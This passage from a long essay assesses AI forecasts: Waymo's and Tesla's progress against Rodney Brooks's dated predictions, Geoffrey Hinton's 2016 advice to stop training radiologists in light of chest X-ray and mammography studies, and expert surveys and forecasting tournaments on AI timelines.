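### What counts as self-driving

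SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of automation, from 0 to 5. At level 1 the car controls either steering or speed. At level 2 it controls both, but the driver has to watch the road. At level 3 it drives itself in some conditions, and the person has to take over when alerted. A level 4 car doesn't need anyone to take over, but it drives itself only in certain places or conditions. Level 5 removes those limits, and no company claims to have reached it.

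Tesla sold level 2 systems under the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", and in 2024 it added "(Supervised)" to the second. A California judge found in late 2025 that this branding had misled buyers. The names also make forecasts harder to judge, because a company can announce "full self-driving" and still require a driver.

When a Waymo car's software can't resolve a situation, a remote worker can look through the car's cameras and, for example, tell it to turn left instead of right. Brooks argues that a car that relies on this help falls short of level 4. But SAE's 2021 definitions allow remote advice at level 4, as long as the remote worker isn't driving the car.

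How much the help matters depends partly on how often the cars need it. Brooks wrote that people believed it was every few miles. In *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, a reader called bhelkey replied that Waymo had driven about 10,000 miles per "disengagement" in 2024. But that figure is from test drives and counts how often a safety driver took over or the system switched itself off. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports California data for the third quarter of 2026, when remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in 33.3 million miles, or about once every 200 miles. This count may leave out help that didn't involve a stop, but both earlier figures look wrong by a factor of around fifty.

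If each of these stops took two minutes of somebody's time, that would be about 60 hours of work a day for some 44,000 rides. A commenter in *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), another Hacker News discussion, compared this kind of saving to factory automation, which paid off once one operator could run eight machines. Waymo needs other workers too, since driving is only part of a taxi driver's job. Brooks mentions people who earn around $20 for going to a stranded car and closing a door a passenger left open.

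### Robotaxis at the end of 2026

Compton (2026) reports in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that Waymo operated in 14 cities after opening in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September. According to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*, the company announced in early 2026 that it was providing 500,000 paid rides a week with about 3,000 cars, up from 50,000 rides a week in May 2024. Uber provides 500,000 rides worldwide every half hour.

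Growth has been uneven. Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents and began a gradual return at the end of July. It gave a record 1.53 million rides in California that September, 50% more than a year earlier, but Hubbard found that it drove almost half its miles in the state that quarter without a passenger. Those empty miles cost money because remote help rises with miles driven.

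There is good evidence that Waymo's driverless cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), who work for Waymo, studied 7.14 million driverless miles. Depending on the version of their paper, they found 0.41 or 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against about 2.8 for human drivers. A peer-reviewed follow-up in Traffic Injury Prevention (2025) covered 56.7 million miles and found about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Waymo employees also did this study, but companies have to report such crashes to the US government, so outsiders can check the counts. Choosing a fair comparison is harder, because human drivers also use other roads and don't report every crash.

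Deaths are still too rare for a firm conclusion. At its recent pace, Waymo drives 275 million miles in about two years in California alone. But its cars have been in fatal crashes, including one in January 2025 in which a speeding driver hit vehicles waiting at a light, one of them an empty Waymo. The human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include these crashes too.

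Waymo's American competitors are far behind. Musk said in October 2025 that Tesla would have 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year. A month later, the fleet was roughly 30 and he was talking about doubling it. Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (July 2026) that Tesla's taxis all still had a person in the car or following close behind. Amazon's Zoox runs cars without steering wheels in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco, but Brooks did not consider the San Francisco service really open to the public.

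Chinese companies are closer to Waymo in scale. Baidu reported more than 250,000 driverless rides in a week in October 2025, and Pony.ai and WeRide also run paid services outside the United States.

### Brooks's dated predictions

Brooks (2018) based *My Dated Predictions* on the observation that people underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after a successful demonstration. He gave most of his predictions as "no earlier than" a certain year and has reviewed them every January since.

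| Prediction for the United States | Date given in 2018 | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major city, with fixed stops and limited hours | not before 2021 | about right: Waymo opened in Phoenix's suburbs in late 2020 and in central Phoenix in 2022 |
| Such taxis in ten major cities | not before 2025 | right: Waymo reached ten in early 2026 |
| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | not before 2028 | almost certainly right, as Waymo is in 14 |
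| Driverless taxis that go between any two points in part of a major city | not before 2032 | Waymo's San Francisco service looks like this and is about eight years early |
| A major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area | between 2027 and 2031 | no sign of it |

Brooks says his forecasts were slightly too optimistic overall, although many readers in 2018 thought they were very pessimistic. The results are good for forecasts made when executives were promising driverless cars within three years.

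Critics in both Hacker News discussions accuse Brooks of choosing definitions that make him right, which bhelkey calls "rules lawyering". One reader argues that Brooks wouldn't admit Waymo's cars were self-driving until Waymo disconnected them from the internet. Another replies that if people operate the cars, the cars aren't driving themselves.

The strict definition matters mainly for the 2032 prediction. Brooks doesn't count Waymo's San Francisco service as an early arrival because remote staff help the cars, and he adds that Waymo often won't drop him at his own house. In July 2026 he relaxed the definition for the 50-city prediction to include services with remote help. This made that prediction harder to get right, but it was still safe. If he applied the relaxed definition to the 2032 prediction too, he would probably have to mark it as a clear miss for being too pessimistic.

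Another objection is that "no earlier than" predictions are easy to get right, because they count as correct even if the event never happens. One defender answers that Brooks was contradicting powerful executives who had promised these things much sooner. That is a good reason to value his predictions for the early 2020s, but it also means his score is better evidence that the executives were wrong than that his own dates were accurate.

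### Wrong about the date, or about more?

Forecasters correctly predicted that driverless taxis were feasible in selected cities, but they got the timing wrong. Christiano expected them in ten cities in about seven years, and it took about ten years. When a reader asked for a new forecast in July 2023, he gave a median of two and a half years for ten of the 50 largest US cities. Waymo was operating in ten cities soon after that period ended, but one of them, Orlando, isn't among the 50 largest, so his target was probably met a few months late. He said he knew little beyond public announcements, but services were already running when he made the second forecast, so he could extrapolate from deployments instead of demonstrations.

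Other forecasts had a different target. Musk's million robotaxis were to be mostly customers' own cars, which new software would make driverless. As of 2026 nobody had shown that this would work, so Musk may have been wrong about the know-how as well as the timing. A private car that can drive itself anywhere a person can drive does not yet exist either, and Waymo's success in areas it has prepared and staffed is only partial evidence that one is close.

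Sceptics made mistakes as well. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described doubters as "ultimately validated" when the authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets. But the order applied only to Cruise. Waymo kept operating, and its paid rides rose tenfold in the two years after May 2024.

Christiano doubts that reliability will delay every use of AI as much as it delayed driverless cars. Driving depends on perception and quick reactions, which Moravec's paradox suggests are hard for machines, and a driver can't take back a mistake. Christiano therefore thinks it would be wrong to expect the same delay in software engineering, where programmers can test code before anyone uses it.

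## Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists

Reading an X-ray looks easier for a machine than driving, because the image doesn't move and developers can test a program on old scans before it affects any patient. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a machine learning conference that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would interpret medical scans better than these doctors within five years, though according to Data Skeptic, a podcast site that recorded the remark in 2017, he also said it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that nobody on stage objected.

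Hinton's reason was that a program could get far more experience than any doctor. Recent results made this plausible. In the ImageNet competition, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses at each. The 2012 winner missed the right category about 15% of the time and the 2015 winner less than 4%, while a researcher who practised the task missed about 5%. By the end of 2017, programs had also matched doctors at recognizing disease in photographs of retinas and skin and in slides of lymph nodes. In November 2017, according to The Economist's *AI, radiology and the future of work*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng wondered whether radiologists should worry about their jobs.

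The forecast ran together three claims:

- A program can match specialists at spotting a particular finding, such as pneumonia, on one kind of scan.
- A program can read any scan from any hospital.
- A program can do a radiologist's job.

The results of the time supported only the claim about particular findings, but the advice to stop training radiologists depended on all three.

### Matching specialists on chest X-rays

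Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2018), in *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis*, trained a neural network called CheXNeXt to recognize 14 findings, using a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays that another program had labelled by searching the radiologists' written reports. Then they gave 420 other X-rays from the collection to the network and to nine radiologists, three of them still in training. The majority vote of a separate panel of three chest specialists counted as the correct answer.

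They compared scores called AUC, the chance that a reader ranks a random scan with the finding above a random scan without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect reader scores 1. These are six of the 14 results:

| Finding | Radiologists | CheXNeXt | Statistically clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.808 | 0.862 | yes, CheXNeXt better |
| Pneumonia | 0.823 | 0.851 | no |
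| Fibrosis (scarring) | 0.897 | 0.806 | no |
| Enlarged heart | 0.888 | 0.831 | yes, radiologists better |
| Hiatal hernia | 0.985 | 0.851 | yes, radiologists better |
| Emphysema | 0.911 | 0.704 | yes, radiologists better |

The other eight findings showed no clear difference. The gap for fibrosis is large, though, and the study may have been too small to confirm it, so this doesn't prove that CheXNeXt and the radiologists performed equally well. The radiologists also worked without the patient's history or earlier scans, which they would normally have. But CheXNeXt read all 420 images in 1.5 minutes, while the radiologists took four hours on average.

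So Hinton was right about some findings within two years. In 1979, MYCIN had also matched specialists at one kind of decision, but hospitals never used it.

### A model that recognized the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested a similar network on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied none of its training data. They trained it on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

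The network had found a shortcut, which was to identify the hospital a scan came from. This helped greatly in predicting pneumonia, because about 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed it, against 1.2% at the NIH. Suppose a rule ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan. About 91% of the scans with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of the scans without it came from the NIH. If you pick one of each at random, the rule ranks them correctly 0.91 × 0.80 = 73% of the time. Another 25% of pairs come from the same hospital, and these ties count as half. The total is about 0.86, which matches the 0.861 that Zech and colleagues measured.

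The researchers trained a network to tell the hospitals apart, and it correctly identified more than 99.9% of the scans from each, partly from details such as the markers that show left and right. They also built training sets in which pneumonia was ten times as common at one hospital as at the other. Training on these sets raised the network's score on new scans from the same two hospitals but not on scans from Indiana.

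The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 makes the network look worse in Indiana than it was, mainly because 0.931 overstated how well it could detect pneumonia anywhere. On Mount Sinai scans alone, where the shortcut was no use, it scored 0.805, and on NIH scans alone it scored 0.733. Performance did fall when the team trained a network on scans from one hospital and tested it on scans from the other. A network trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 there and 0.717 at the NIH. The Indiana figure is imprecise because it is based on only 39 pneumonia cases.

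Developers can reduce this problem by training on scans from many hospitals, but a buyer still has to check the program locally. Limited coverage is another problem. Eadicicco (2026), in *This job has become the ultimate case study*, reports that 1,041 of the 1,357 AI devices authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration are for radiology. Most of them look for one or a few findings or improve the image, so having many devices is still far from having one program that can read any scan.

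### How much of the job is reading scans?

In 2012 an observer followed 14 radiologists at three hospitals near Vancouver for about 154 working hours. Diagnostic Imaging's *Diagnostic Radiologists Do More Than Interpret Images* (2013) reports that they spent 36.4% of their time interpreting images. According to Health Imaging's *Noninterpretative duties gobble more than half of the work day*, they spent 12.7% preparing and monitoring scans and 10.9% on image-guided procedures such as biopsies. They also interacted with colleagues about six times an hour.

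The share varies with the hospital and the definition. Another study, in *Image interpretation vs. workflow interruption* (Radiology Business), found 52%. Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz (2025) gets 66.7% in *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* by averaging the Vancouver study with one of a trainee, but his figure includes procedures as well as interpretation.

Such figures show only that a program that reads scans can't do a radiologist's whole job, though people often cite them as evidence that radiologists are safe. If the program took over all the interpretation and nothing else changed, hospitals would need about 36% to 52% fewer radiologist hours. Whether radiologists keep their jobs therefore depends on how much of the reading AI takes over and how many more scans doctors order.

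Langlotz, also one of the CheXNeXt researchers, estimated the effect of 15 uses of AI on each task, using his own judgment where published evidence was missing. He projects that AI will cut radiologists' hours by 33% within five years, with a range of 14% to 49%. Most of the projected saving comes from programs that draft reports and programs that dismiss normal X-rays and mammograms without a radiologist. He expects the detection and triage tools already on the market to save hardly any time, because a radiologist still looks at every scan and has to deal with false alarms.

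He expects growth in scanning to more than make up for the lost hours, but his own figures make the outcome close. If each scan takes a third less time, the number of scans has to rise by half to keep radiologists as busy as before. He says the number of scans such as CT and MRI nearly doubled in the past decade, which is about 41% every five years. But he thinks his projection is near the upper end of what will happen, because hospitals won't adopt everything at once.

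### More scans and more radiologists

American hospitals kept training radiologists, and in 2025 they offered a record 1,208 training places. Radiologists' average pay that year was $571,000, according to Fortune. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment in radiology will grow 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists' census for 2024 found 29% fewer radiologists than hospitals needed.

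Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, mentions alongside the forecast a shortage of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. That shortage is irrelevant to the forecast, because technologists operate the scanners and Hinton was talking about the doctors who read the results.

Use of AI has grown at the same time. In a 2024 survey by European researchers, 48% of the 572 radiologists who replied were using it, up from 20% in 2018, although enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. Some of this AI creates work. It can produce a good MRI image from fewer measurements, so a hospital can scan more patients a day, and radiologists have to read the extra scans. In Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos*, José Luis del Cura, who runs a hospital radiology department in Spain, said that diagnostic tools have often paradoxically increased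 demand for reports. A colleague, Álvaro Palazón, said that programs flag nipples on chest X-rays as possible tumours, which can lead to more tests.

### Liability and payment

Liability gives hospitals another reason to keep a radiologist involved. The doctor who signs a report is responsible for it. If a program reported alone, its maker or the hospital would be liable for a missed cancer. But if a radiologist has to check every scan, the program saves much less time.

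Payment rules have a similar effect in the United States. Medicare, the public insurer for older people, pays for a doctor's interpretation of a scan but usually pays nothing extra for an AI reading. A hospital that buys an AI program therefore has to recover the cost by reading more scans or avoiding mistakes. US law also requires a qualified doctor to interpret every mammogram.

Another Spanish radiologist, Ángel Morales, told Xataka that European law forbids AI to replace radiologists. The EU's AI Act does require human oversight of high-risk systems, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties can't explain why radiologists have kept their jobs so far. European law also allowed a program called ChestLink, certified in 2022, to report normal chest X-rays with no radiologist involved.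 When Danish researchers tested it the next year on X-rays from 1,529 patients, it recognized 99% of the abnormal ones but could clear only about 8% of the total with enough confidence.

### The MASAI trial

The best evidence in Hinton's favour comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to reading with AI support. The AI program marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them would read it.

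| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The radiologists made 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened, without a significant rise in false alarms. Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more isn't automatically good. The trial's main test was therefore the number of interval cancers, which appear after a clear result and before the next screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the result is good evidence that AI support did not lead to many more missed cancers. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out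 that the trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or the detection of harmless cancers.

The program mostly replaced the second reader. Radiologists read each mammogram about 1.15 times on average instead of 2.07, and always at least once. In the United States, usually only one radiologist reads a mammogram, so there is no second reader to replace. Screening is also unusually suitable for AI because the reader checks every image for the same thing and usually doesn't find it.

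Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing whether AI could replace radiologists. According to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, which met the trial's standard for being no worse. Outside radiology, Sánchez describes a program that checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes without a specialist. In a trial of 900 people, it caught 87.2% of cases and cleared 90.7% of people without such damage. The program has had its own US billing code since 2021, and its maker accepts liability for its diagnoses, so people can solve the problems of payment and liability when a program is good enough at a narrow task.

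Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* says that many Swedish regions have begun using the MASAI method. As with driverless cars, people have first used AI where they could narrow the task.

### Early or mistaken?

In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only the analysis of images. AuntMinnieEurope's *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists* reports that he thinks he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects "a combination of A.I. and a radiologist" to interpret most medical images, more efficiently and accurately than before.

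His clarification fits the prediction, since "do better than radiologists" could easily refer to reading images. It doesn't justify the advice, which was about the whole profession and assumed that hospitals would adopt the programs quickly and that demand for scans wouldn't grow much. The new forecast also has no date, and it may even underestimate the programs. Sánchez cites experiments in which doctors became much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong. If programs become better than radiologists at reading scans, a radiologist who overrules them could make the results worse.

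One reader of the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* restated the 2016 remark as a testable prediction that by November 2026 deep learning would be able to replace radiologists completely, apart from any legal requirement for a doctor. The forecast failed by that standard. Hinton's narrower claim about images has come true for some findings and some kinds of screening, but nobody has shown that it holds for most hospital scans.

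Hinton's forecast would prove to have been early if programs working alone missed no more disease and raised no more false alarms than radiologists on most kinds of scan, at hospitals that had supplied no training data. A convincing trial would randomize patients, as MASAI did, but have the program read one group's scans without a radiologist. For the claim about jobs to hold, hospitals would also have to need fewer radiologists while the number of scans kept rising. If programs read most scans alone by 2036 but hospitals are still hiring radiologists, Hinton will have been early about what the programs could do and wrong that they would replace the profession.

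AI could eventually replace radiologists but do so too late to justify the advice to stop training them. People who began training in 2016 qualified in the early 2020s, during a shortage. Even if the job disappears in the late 2030s, they will have had about fifteen years of well-paid work, and hospitals would have been even shorter of radiologists without them.

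## Collected forecasts: what surveys and scored predictions show

Forecasts like Simon's and Hinton's are famous largely because they failed, so anyone who reads only famous forecasts will conclude that people expect too much of AI too soon. A collection of forecasts is a fairer test, as long as nobody chose them for how they turned out. Existing collections include both underestimates and overestimates of how fast AI would progress.

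### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the internet for predictions about AI. They found 257 made between 1950 and 2012, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reduced each of these 95 predictions to a single year and looked for patterns.

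Turning forecasts into single dates took some guesswork, because "within thirty years" can mean any time in the next thirty years or roughly at the end of them. Armstrong explained in *AI timeline prediction data* that he used either a date the forecaster had given or the midpoint of a range. "In about 100 years" could therefore become 100 years and "within about 100 years" 50, though AI Impacts, in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, doubts that people who use these phrases mean such different things. Armstrong also included his own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207, which he no longer believed.

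The predicted dates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 years even without those after 2100, according to a later summary by Armstrong and colleagues. Over a third of the forecasters put AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were writing, and the predictions that had already failed followed the same pattern. Forecasters may choose such dates because they are near enough to interest an audience and far enough away that few people will remember to check them, but the database can't show whether this is the reason. AI Impacts found practically no correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted number of years until AI, so the forecasters showed no sign of the Maes-Garreau law, the suspected tendency to predict AI just in time to save oneself from dying.

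Armstrong and Sotala's most noticed finding, that experts agreed on a date for AI no more than non-experts did, came from a misread spreadsheet. The reported standard deviations were 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for whether somebody was an expert. The column that Armstrong and Sotala had used recorded how each person arrived at the prediction, and "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. That entry apparently covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. An expert who gave an argument therefore counted as a non-expert, and Kurzweil, Moravec, Good and Brooks each appeared in both groups.

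Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, put it down to a misunderstanding about how he had coded the data, and pointed out that Grace could find it only because they had published the data. Armstrong then compared the groups properly:

| Forecasters | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
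| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Predictions differ with the forecaster's background. AI Impacts cut the database to 65 entries by removing duplicates and doubtful cases, which left 13 AGI researchers and 16 other AI researchers with predictions from 2000 or later. The median date was 2033 for the AGI researchers and 2051 for the others. AGI researchers may expect AGI sooner because they know more about it, or they may have chosen the subject because they already thought it was close. The data can't distinguish these explanations, and the groups are small.

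The cleaned database gives some support to the early forecasters' reputation for optimism. All six predictions from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away, and 30 years was the median for the whole collection. If early forecasters were no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of this would be $0.5^6$, or about 1.6%. But AI Impacts also found that surveys tend to give dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people, as Michie's poll had suggested for the 1970s.

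### Every task or every job

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences. It has both asked everyone the same question and given random groups different versions to measure how much the wording matters. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. Some forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast full automation of labour (FAOL), which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

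Both definitions ask what is feasible, regardless of whether anyone adopts it. Both also exclude work such as jury service, where being human is the point. Jobs consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task they should be able to do every job, and the two dates ought to be about the same. These are the years by which the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance:

| Survey | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
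|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2136 | about 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The figures for 2024 come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about the latest round. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, so the HLMI date of 2042 doesn't reflect progress made in between.

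Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. One possible cause is that only people answering the HLMI question were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. In the raw answers published in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), the median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years, but FAOL only a 10% chance within 50. For disruption alone to bring 50% down to 10%, respondents would need to think it about 80% likely. That seems far too gloomy for a group whose median estimate of the risk of human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%.

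The order of the questions may matter more. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation that would be among the last. Thinking about particular jobs probably reminds people of awkward tasks that they overlook when asked about "every task". The HLMI definition includes those tasks too. The blogger Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls it a very high bar because it covers physical as well as intellectual work. Respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics as the last to be automated, ahead of healthcare and management. Computing and mathematics jobs are close to the respondents' own, and they include some of the work that AI had changed most by 2026.

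Another possibility is that people read FAOL as requiring employers to adopt the machines, despite the instruction. Even a RAND review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), states that the FAOL estimate requires "economic deployment", which the survey's definition explicitly rules out. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, and its human authors checked it.

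Adamczewski found that the media and other writers have reported the HLMI date far more often than the FAOL date. He prefers to combine the answers to both questions and use medians, which gives 2073. The same survey can therefore support a headline of 2047, 2073 or 2116.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also varied how people could answer. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The others gave its probability within 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with settled views would give consistent answers to both versions, but the two halves of the sample did not:

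| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| When will HLMI have a 50% chance? | in 20 years |
| What is its chance within 20 years? | 30% |
| What is its chance within 40 years? | 50% |

The combined forecasts of Grace and colleagues put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 17 years ahead when respondents were asked for a year, and 34 years ahead when they were asked for a probability. Grace and colleagues give both versions equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate. Their published date of 2047, 24 years after the survey, is a compromise between the two.

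The method of combining answers also affects the forecast. Researchers can't just average the years, because a few people give such enormous numbers that the average answer to the first question in the table was 1,310 years. Grace and colleagues instead fit a probability curve to each person's three answers and average the curves. This gives confident people a lot of influence over the early years. In the 2023 survey's combined forecast, HLMI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. An average of 10% could result from one person in ten being certain and the other nine thinking it impossible. Adamczewski found a similar split for FAOL by 2100, with one large group of respondents near 0% and another near 100%.

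The researchers may not realize how much they disagree. The middle 70% of respondents gave probabilities from 4% to 75% for HLMI within 20 years. Yet only 10% of those AI Impacts asked thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI will arrive.

Because the wording stays nearly the same from one survey to the next, changes in the answers are more informative than any particular date. Between 2016 and 2024, the forecast for HLMI moved from 45 years ahead to 18, so it has not stayed a constant distance away. But 18 years is within the 15 to 25 years that forecasters have favoured since the 1950s, and a sceptic could say that the researchers have merely adopted the same habit.

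It is also unclear why the forecasts changed. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which came before and after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for FAOL moved 48 years earlier. The dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average, and eleven of them moved later. If researchers had based their long-range forecasts on their expectations about particular tasks, the two sets of dates would probably have moved by more similar amounts.

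### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of how well the best AI systems would do on four benchmarks by the end of June 2022. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. Another was MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law and medicine. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a company that offers prizes for accuracy. Steinhardt compared their median forecasts with the results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022):

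| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 13% | 50% |
| MMLU | 57% | 68% |
| Recognizing actions in short videos | 73% | 75% |
| Classifying images that someone has altered to fool the system | 70% | 67% |

When the forecasters started, the best score on MATH was 6.9%, or odds of 0.07 correct answers for every wrong one. They expected those odds to roughly double in a year and the score to pass 50% only in 2025. Instead, the odds rose almost fourteenfold in that year. Two of the four results, including the one for MATH, fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence ranges.

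The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, held a larger tournament in 2022. Its participants included experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier questions about politics and economics. The institute's review in 2025 gives the probabilities that they had assigned to what then happened:

| Outcome by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
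|---|---|---|
| The score that AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score that AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The median superforecaster expected an AI to win Olympiad gold in 2035 and the median expert in 2030, but it happened in 2025. The participants expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to get cheap faster than it did, so they were not too cautious about all technology.

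A forecaster who gives 2.3% to an event that happens isn't necessarily a bad one, because about two in every hundred events given that probability should happen. The same improvement in language models produced all three of these results, so they count as one large surprise rather than three independent ones. They are still good evidence that the participants underestimated language models, but weaker evidence that forecasters underestimate AI in general.

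The AI researchers in the 2023 survey seem to have made a similar mistake. They expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish. Language models were already proving new results by 2026, so a date of 2045 looks much too late. In the 2016 survey, researchers expected AI to write a good high-school essay in about 2026, but ChatGPT could do it in 2022.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders and superforecasters every month. In a 2026 post, it wrote that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's views on AGI from April and May of that year. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that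 AGI exists. If AGI arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

That question uses a demanding definition of AGI, which requires AI to do better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. An expert who underestimates benchmark scores may still be right about how long AI will take to meet that definition.

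### High scores and few replacements

Forecasters can underestimate how fast AI will improve on benchmarks and overestimate how fast it will replace workers, because these are very different targets. A benchmark's questions stay the same, so developers can collect similar ones, train on them and report the best result. The forecast comes true as soon as one system reaches the score once. To replace a worker, a system has to handle the many unusual cases that come up in the job and cost less than the worker, and an employer has to be willing to use it.

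*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) had experienced workers judge how well language models did more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the models' work was good enough to use about 60% of the time in mid-2024 and more than 70% of the time in late 2025. If this trend continues, the figure for most text-based tasks will be between 88% and 97% by 2030.

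Even a high success rate leaves a lot of checking. Suppose a job consists of ten such tasks a week, and a failure on one doesn't affect the others. A model with a 70% success rate would complete all ten successfully in only 3% of weeks ($0.7^{10}$). At 95%, it would do so in 60% of weeks, and somebody would still have to find the mistakes in the others. Mertens and colleagues also set a low standard for "good enough", counting work of minimally sufficient quality.

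Other delays begin once a system is capable. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and actually doing half of them the "diffusion gap". He thinks there is an even chance that this gap will be shorter than ten years. He notes that personal computers took about twenty years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most of them.

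Few workers say that AI has replaced them. In a summer 2026 YouGov poll of 1,250 employed Americans, about 3% said they had lost a job because of AI, and about 9% said it had helped them get a promotion (reported in Inc. Russia, 2026). The poll probably understates job losses because it left out people who had lost a job and not found another, but the undercount would have to be very large for replacement to be widespread.

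The evidence for this explanation is weaker on late replacement than on early scores. The evidence on scores comes from tournaments, whose organizers wrote the questions before anyone knew the answers, while most of the evidence on replacement comes from well-known cases such as driverless cars and radiologists. The surveys can't yet help, because their dates for full automation are decades away. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put 47% of American jobs at high risk of automation. But they were estimating which jobs machines might be able to do, so counting the jobs that remain doesn't show whether they were right.

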